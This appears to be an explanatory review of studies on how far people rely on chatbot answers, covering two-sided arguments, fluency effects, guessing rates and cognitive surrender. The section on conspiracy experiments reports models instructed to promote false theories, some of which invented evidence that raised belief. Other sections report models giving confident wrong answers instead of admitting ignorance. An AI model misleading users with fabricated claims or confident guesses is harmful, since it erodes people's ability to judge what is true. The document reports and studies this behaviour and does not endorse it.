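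All these differences are small for groups of this size. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the answer-only group and the group that read both sides differed by about seven wrong answers accepted. Even if every judgment were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The increase in right answers accepted by trace readers is less likely to be due to chance, but it is one of many comparisons. The article's main text gives no significance tests. Its tables are also inconsistent by about a point in places, and the whole range in judgment accuracy is under seven points.

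Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 57% of the traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning seems to have made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it.

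### Arguments on both sides

People who read traces and people who read two-sided arguments both judged answers with 60.4% accuracy, but they made different mistakes. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, trace readers would accept 75 of the right ones and reject 46 of the wrong ones, while readers of two-sided arguments would accept 68 and reject 53. The traces helped people recognise right answers, while the two-sided arguments made them somewhat better at both recognising right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

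Whether it is better to show readers a trace or arguments for both sides depends on which mistake does more harm. The grant applicant in the first section could lose the grant by believing a false deadline, but would only make an unnecessary phone call by doubting a true one. Two-sided arguments suit that case, though less well if the model is usually right. If a model were right 90% of the time and readers accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the experiment, trace readers would judge 72% of answers correctly and readers of both sides 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time.

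The idea of showing people arguments for both sides goes back at least to *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which tested it with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, its arguments for both sides, ten passages from Wikipedia, or the passages together with the explanation. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

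| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

A correct explanation raised people's accuracy by 26 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14, because people mostly went along with what they read. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. When asked for their reasons, they commonly said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT was right more often than not, its explanations still raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. People were about as accurate with the Wikipedia passages (73%), but took two and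 a half times as long.

Arguments for both sides removed the harm but also more than half of the benefit. ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, so the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with the ordinary explanation. Showing both sides lowered accuracy by 14 points where ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 where ChatGPT was wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is wrong more than 14/(14 + 21), or 40%, of the time. The same calculation for the exam problems, comparing two-sided with one-sided arguments, gives a threshold of 36%. Palod and colleagues set the error rate at 50%, above both thresholds. Much of the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments therefore depends on a model that is wrong unusually often, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

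The two experiments also differed in whether people knew the model's own answer. Participants in the exam study could still see it, but Si and colleagues' participants read both sides without being told which one matched ChatGPT's answer, so they lacked a fairly reliable hint. This may be why showing both sides did more harm in that earlier experiment.

### How much does knowing the subject help?

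Before seeing the AI's answer to each exam problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. In the answer-only group, people who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time. Those who thought they might solve the problem did so 47% of the time, the same as those who said they couldn't. It seems that knowing the answer helped people judge the model, but general familiarity with this kind of problem did not.

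However, only the people who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before they saw the model's. Committing to an answer first can reduce overreliance, so some of the protection may have come from writing the answer down rather than from knowing it. These people were also less accurate when they had more to read, at 64% with a trace and 62% with arguments on both sides. The extra text may have led some of them to give up answers they knew. But few participants knew the answers to such hard problems, so these percentages may come from very few judgments (8 correct out of 13, for example, would give 62%).

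*Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, found that people who had passed a quiz on a subject still mostly missed the chatbot's errors about it. One explanation is that they didn't know the specific facts the chatbot got wrong, since someone can know a good deal about the French Revolution without knowing when a particular decree passed. Another is that they knew the facts but didn't compare them with what they were reading. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know whether each reader knew the fact in question.

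Either way, the result is a reason to doubt the common advice that chatbots are safe to use on subjects one already knows. People who know something about a subject may feel able to judge the answers, but they probably ask mostly about the parts they don't know.

Fluent writing may make it harder for people to use what they know. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how well an answer read, and well-written errors passed as credible. A friendly manner may have a similar effect. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people in a Penn State experiment trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

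People can also reject correct answers because of what they think they know. In Si and colleagues' experiment, participants who went against a correct explanation were relying on personal knowledge or a guess 46% of the time. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room for prisoners at Alcatraz because they vaguely remembered a tour of the island.

### Is the truth more persuasive?

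In a conversation, a model can answer objections and bring in more evidence. This might favour the truth, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

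The first three experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A version without its safety training raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. On average, then, arguing against a theory changed belief about as much as arguing for it. Arguing against did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the arguments against.

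The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points and lowered it by 17 to 25. The fact-check rated 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories as false, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Belief still rose by 16 points among people who talked to Gemini, which is strong evidence that people can't pick out false statements in the middle of a conversation.

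GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theories in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against them instead, so belief in them fell by 14 points.

An instruction to be accurate also made a large difference. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. When told to argue for a theory, the model then raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than without the instruction, but it still lowered belief by 11 points when told to argue against one. The smaller increase came partly from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it began laying out facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as it did without the instruction.

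The effect that remained came mostly from true statements. With the instruction, 6% of the model's claims supporting the theories were false, down from 23%, but the model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. Checking each claim separately wouldn't protect a reader from this. The truth's advantage therefore came from limits on what the model would say, and there is little sign that readers got better at noticing when it misled them.

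These experiments show how far a model can mislead people when it is trying to, which differs from making an honest mistake about a deadline. The participants had also picked theories they were undecided about, so the results may not apply to people with firm views. Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. After they heard the case against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Some people may have had doubts that their belief ratings didn't capture, or worried about looking foolish.

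### When people do notice errors

People catch errors mainly when they can compare the answer with their own knowledge of the fact, another source, or another part of the same answer. Si and colleagues asked participants to explain their judgments. Among those who had only ChatGPT's explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation was "actually agreeing with the claim".

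Two-sided arguments gave people more opportunities of this kind. In 27% of cases, people settled on an answer because both arguments ended up supporting it, which sometimes happened when ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side. A model that argues more consistently will leave fewer of these clues. Without them, readers have to judge which side sounds stronger, and a wrong argument can sound very convincing. For example, ChatGPT supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by stating that he ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth, and some participants believed it.

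Source material is more dependable if people use it. Among participants who had both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation, 64% of those who caught an error did so from the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, participants who had both judged only 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. The difference is uncertain because each group had 16 people, but it suggests that an explanation can distract readers from the evidence beside it.

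A warning can also help people notice some errors. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. When warned that the content might be inaccurate, participants rated both kinds of hallucination as less accurate, but not the genuine answers. If the warning had only made people more suspicious, it would have lowered all the ratings, so it seems to have helped them notice some errors they would otherwise have missed.

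People also revise their beliefs when someone points out the errors. In the first conspiracy experiment, some participants heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues then told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation went through its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

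## Do people know which questions a model is likely to get right?

People often decide whether to trust a chatbot before it has answered. A grant applicant who has seen a chatbot draft a sound budget may assume that it also knows the application deadline, and an applicant who has seen it get a sum wrong may never ask it about money again. Both are predicting the chatbot's accuracy on one task from its performance on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern in these predictions the human generalization function.

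### From one question to another

In their notation, $b(x\mid f)$ is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly. After the person sees how the model handled another question, $x'$, the belief becomes $b(x\mid x',f)$. The change in belief is

$$\Delta(x\mid x',f)=b(x\mid x',f)-b(x\mid f)$$

The researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to get a question right, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They didn't name the model. The 16,347 questions covered 79 tasks and came from MMLU, the exam collection that Steyvers and colleagues also used, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems meant to be difficult for language models.

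For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and concentrated on those. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

The changes were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT's predictions of whether people would revise their estimate had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right. So people pay attention to what the questions are about. They also react more to wrong answers, after which BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46%, compared with 32% after right ones. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would rarely affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer might well do so.

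### How a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do all three kinds of mathematics.

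If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. The user gives the stronger model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The stronger model's accuracy in use is therefore 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model, even though the stronger model does at least as well on every question. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but the user is better off with the weaker model if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

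The researchers looked for this effect in eight models, the most capable of which was GPT-4, released in 2023. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer from each model, and scored those beliefs with this formula:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the person's belief that it will. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong, and a value of 99 suits someone who would first want to be 99% sure it was right. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

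With $\alpha$ at 1, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). With $\alpha$ at 99, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). A plausible reason is that GPT-4 got more of the first questions right, which raised people's expectations for the second question whether or not GPT-4 could answer it.

The reversal is very small, though. At 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 63% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. These are estimated beliefs on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a two-point difference is weak evidence that people did worse with GPT-4. The evidence is better that people didn't foresee the errors of any of the eight models.

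Some of those errors would have been hard to predict. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical problem. Participants who saw the first answer raised their estimates of how likely the model was to solve the second.

### Is what is hard for people also hard for the model?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge a model much as they would judge a student. If a student fails an easy question, that is strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard question is strong evidence of high ability. This works for a model only if it finds the same questions hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call the assumption that it does human projection, and write it as

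$$\tilde{\delta}^{A}=\lambda\,\delta^{H}+(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

How hard a person expects a task to be for the AI, $\tilde{\delta}^{A}$, is a mixture of how hard it is for humans, $\delta^{H}$, and how hard it really is for the AI, $\delta^{A}$. The degree of projection, $\lambda$, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests, and defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right in August 2023. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a question barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

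People relied on human difficulty anyway. One group of 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and another of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, expected success fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. If people think difficulty reduces success equally in both cases, the ratio of these drops implies that $\lambda$ is about a half. After participants saw a result on another question, their expectations fell further if it was a failure on an easier question and rose further if it was a success on a harder one, as the student comparison predicts.

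These beliefs also affected which tasks people gave to the AI. In a second experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 tasks, one at a time, to either humans or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more easy tasks and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy tasks to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would give 14.4 successes on average, compared with 13.2 for giving every task to the AI.

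When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does, 34% of participants gave it every task, even after 60 rounds of feedback. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. The groups were small and the increase in best choices is barely significant, but both changes fit the idea that a humanlike manner encourages people to expect humanlike strengths and weaknesses. People may also expect models to make humanlike choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf were closer to what humans chose than to what the model chose.

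### Strange mistakes and a parenting chatbot

Projection can also put people off a chatbot that is usually right. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, answers questions about pregnancy and raising children, and sometimes misunderstands what a parent is asking. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about brands of baby food is as useless as advice about where to install the seat, but it is a much stranger and less understandable mistake.

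Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real Dewey failures, one understandable and one strange, whose answers parents had rated as equally useless. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents either the understandable failures or the strange ones. The strange failures lowered belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones, and trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who saw strange failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second later used it.

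Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction misguided because parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But the participants saw only failures, and without other evidence they might reasonably have treated an answer about baby food as a worse sign than one about where the car seat goes. People clearly react strongly to strange errors, but it is less clear how wrong they were to do so, given what they had seen.

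### No safe level of difficulty

How hard people find a question isn't always as poor a guide to a model's accuracy as it was for those mathematics questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied several families of models and found that the models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger models with more training to follow instructions made errors at every level of difficulty, and people couldn't reliably catch those errors at any level, so users couldn't safely assume that a model would get an easy question right.

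Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The larger, more heavily trained ones were more likely to give plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently accepted as correct. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that asking users to correct the errors is not a solution.

All of these models predate 2025. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from models too new for the article, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. They call the examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how common they are.

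Models in 2026 are far more capable, but their performance is still uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of an index that combines many tests, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick called one of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and "jagged" means that it is much better at some tasks than others.

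An update can also make a model worse at a particular task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the testing company's overall index but 14 points lower on a software question-answering test, where it left out key facts more often. Users who had learned from experience to rely on the old version for such questions would have expected too much of the new one.

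### How often do models guess?

Models also differ in how often they admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, there are 3,000 questions, and models answer them in their own words without tools such as web search. The test's "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate:

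$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect answers}}{\text{incorrect answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026, the rate among leading models ran from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The formula leaves out the questions that a model gets right, so Astra's rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the hundredth would have a guessing rate of 100%. One that got ten right and 45 wrong and declined the other 45 would have a rate of 50%, despite making 45 times as many errors.

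The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is its guessing rate multiplied by the share it doesn't get right. The table shows this result for October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its guessing rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
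|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | 4% | 11% | 50% |
| Right, out of all questions | 48% | 58% | 65% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Partial or not attempted | 50% | 37% | 17% |
| Right, out of right and wrong answers only | 96% | 93% | 79% |

Probably no more than about a fifth of Astra's answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right, so Astra must have done at least about as well as Opus.

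The last row matters most to someone who has asked a hard question and received a definite answer. Such an answer is correct about 96% of the time if it comes from Argon and about 79% of the time if it comes from Opus. However, Opus gets 65% of the questions right and Argon gets 48%, so a user who judged the models by how many questions they could answer would trust Opus more, even though a given answer from Argon is more likely to be correct. The right level of trust can also change between releases from the same company. Carbon, which came after Argon, got 10 percentage points more of the questions right but guessed nearly three times as often on the questions it did not get right.

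Argon's results also show that models need not go from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly, the shift that Zhou and colleagues described. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The three models in the table give several times as many right answers as wrong ones, on a version of the test that is harder for most models.

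None of these percentages would apply to everyday questions. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and a chatbot with web search could look up many of the remaining answers. Other tests also report a "hallucination rate", but their figures are so different that they can't be measures of the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later that day gave 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%.

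## Do people rely on model advice too much or too little?

People overrely on a chatbot when they accept its wrong answers and underrely on it when they reject its correct ones. Nobody can overrely on a model that is always right or underrely on one that is always wrong. Between these extremes, someone with fixed habits can rely too much on a less accurate model and too little on a more accurate one.

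### How the balance shifts with accuracy

Suppose a user accepts 75% of a model's correct answers and 57% of its wrong ones. These are close to the rates Palod and colleagues found among people who read one-sided arguments for the answers. The table shows how this user would handle 1,000 answers from models of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the model | 50% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 285 | 171 | 29 |
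| Correct answers rejected | 125 | 175 | 238 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 43% | 25% | 4% |

At 50% accuracy, the user accepts a wrong answer more than twice as often as rejecting a correct one. At 95%, the user rejects a correct answer about eight times as often as accepting a wrong one. The two errors are equally common at an accuracy of

$$a^{*}=\frac{w}{w+(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the share of correct answers that the user accepts and $w$ is the share of wrong answers accepted. Here $a^{*}$ is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.25), or about 70%.

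A real user might start accepting more answers after noticing that a model was nearly always right. The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. At 95% accuracy, the 29 wrong answers accepted would do more total harm than the 238 correct ones rejected if accepting a wrong answer were more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

The same behaviour can support opposite conclusions, depending on how researchers report it. If a user accepts 57% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, comparing those rates makes overreliance look like the bigger problem, whatever the model's accuracy. But if researchers count how many errors of each kind the user makes, overreliance is more common only when the model's accuracy is below about 70%.

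### Advice that was almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what people do when the available advice is bad. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that few web pages describe, so that a model trained largely on online text would tend to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

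In Study 1a, some participants could ask the model each question and the others had no AI. "I don't know" responses, including blanks, made up 36% of answers without AI and 6% with it. The tool failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used answers stored from Study 1a. In Study 1b, the "I don't know" rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know". In Studies 2 and 3, participants could choose whether to see the advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Studies 3 and 4 also reminded people of the payment rule at every question.

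| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people who had the AI were correct about a third as often as those who didn't, so the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right. Two of the 18 stored answers (a white uniform and a green turtle) matched ones that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11% at most. People who had the AI scored close to that.

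Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6, close to the 28% of answers that were correct. With AI, it averaged 75.9, although only 10% of answers were correct. Confidence with AI was about the same, 73.5, when people could also win or lose money.

Money made people rely on the advice less. The average number of questions on which they asked for it, out of six, fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. With AI available, money raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. It raised "I don't know" responses by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4 but hardly at all in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on these responses, but they found no significant evidence of this.

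Under the payment rule, answering a question was worthwhile only if a person had a better than even chance of being right. The averages in Study 4 imply a loss of about 39 cents over the six questions for people who saw the advice and 4 cents for those who didn't.

Participants mostly learned wrong answers from the model, so the fall in "I don't know" responses shows how readily they accepted what it told them. With an accurate model, the same fall might only mean that people had learned the right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had no good way to find out that the model was unreliable, and people whose own chatbots usually get film questions right could reasonably have trusted this one.

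The experiments can't show whether advice usually helps. The researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Deferring as much to one of those models might have raised people's scores. Participants also saw almost no correct advice, so they had few chances to reject advice they should have followed.

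### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people both correct and wrong advice. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands part of a task to a tool but stays in charge of the result.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot running the 2024 model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification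 each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Overall, their confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

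The 79.8% probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would therefore have made the same mistakes without it. Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to think, because they may have thought about it and found it convincing. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

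Even so, people with the chatbot did slightly better overall, solving about 51% of the puzzles. Correct advice raised their success rate by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so on these figures access helps whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. Many people also missed out on good advice. When the chatbot was set to be right, people still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, and most of them hadn't asked for its advice. Underreliance strictly means rejecting advice, but not asking for good advice has the same result.

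In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate with and without the chatbot. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% among people who got neither money nor feedback. It also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers (92% compared with 88%). The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

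People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was set to give a right or wrong answer.

### People who reject good advice

Before chatbots were common, much of the research on computer advice examined people's reluctance to take it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises later research in which people often preferred their own or another person's judgment even when they knew the algorithm was more accurate and ignoring it would cost them money. One explanation, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), is that people want perfect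 predictions and have little tolerance for a machine's errors.

Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019: people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because someone can favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it make a mistake. The film experiments fit the first half of this pattern, since participants had little chance to discover the AI's errors. Shaw and Nave's third experiment fits the second half less well. People who got feedback and money rejected more of the wrong answers but fewer of the correct ones, so they became more selective, not simply more averse.

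People who think well of an adviser don't always follow its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. This is another reason not to infer reliance from stated trust, though it isn't evidence of underreliance, because a donation has no correct answer.

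The broadest evidence on whether people make good use of AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of this evidence predates current language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of it, but when the human was better alone, the combination beat the human by 0.46.

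If a person receives an AI's answer and makes the final decision, their joint accuracy is

$$\text{joint accuracy}=\text{AI's accuracy}-\text{correct advice rejected}+\text{wrong advice corrected}$$

with every term as a share of all cases. Accepting wrong advice doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the score where the AI alone would have put it. A pair can therefore fall below the AI's own accuracy only if the person rejects correct advice more often than they correct wrong advice. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. They must have spoiled more of the AI's answers than they repaired, by 4 percentage points. With pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at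 deciding when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn how accurate the AI was, so it is understandable that they didn't always follow its advice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included experiments that told participants the correct answers. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those experiments, though the evidence is tentative.

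The shortfall also appears with a newer language model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of used cars whether the prices in online listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them on each listing, and the researchers chose listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were right about 64% of the time. They would have done 11 percentage points better by always agreeing with the AI.

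Yet the same people accepted 61% of the wrong advice they saw. Extra information didn't make participants more selective. Some saw only GPT-5.1's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, each with an explanation. The second group accepted more of the correct advice (77% compared with 68%) but also more of the wrong advice (65% compared with 56%).

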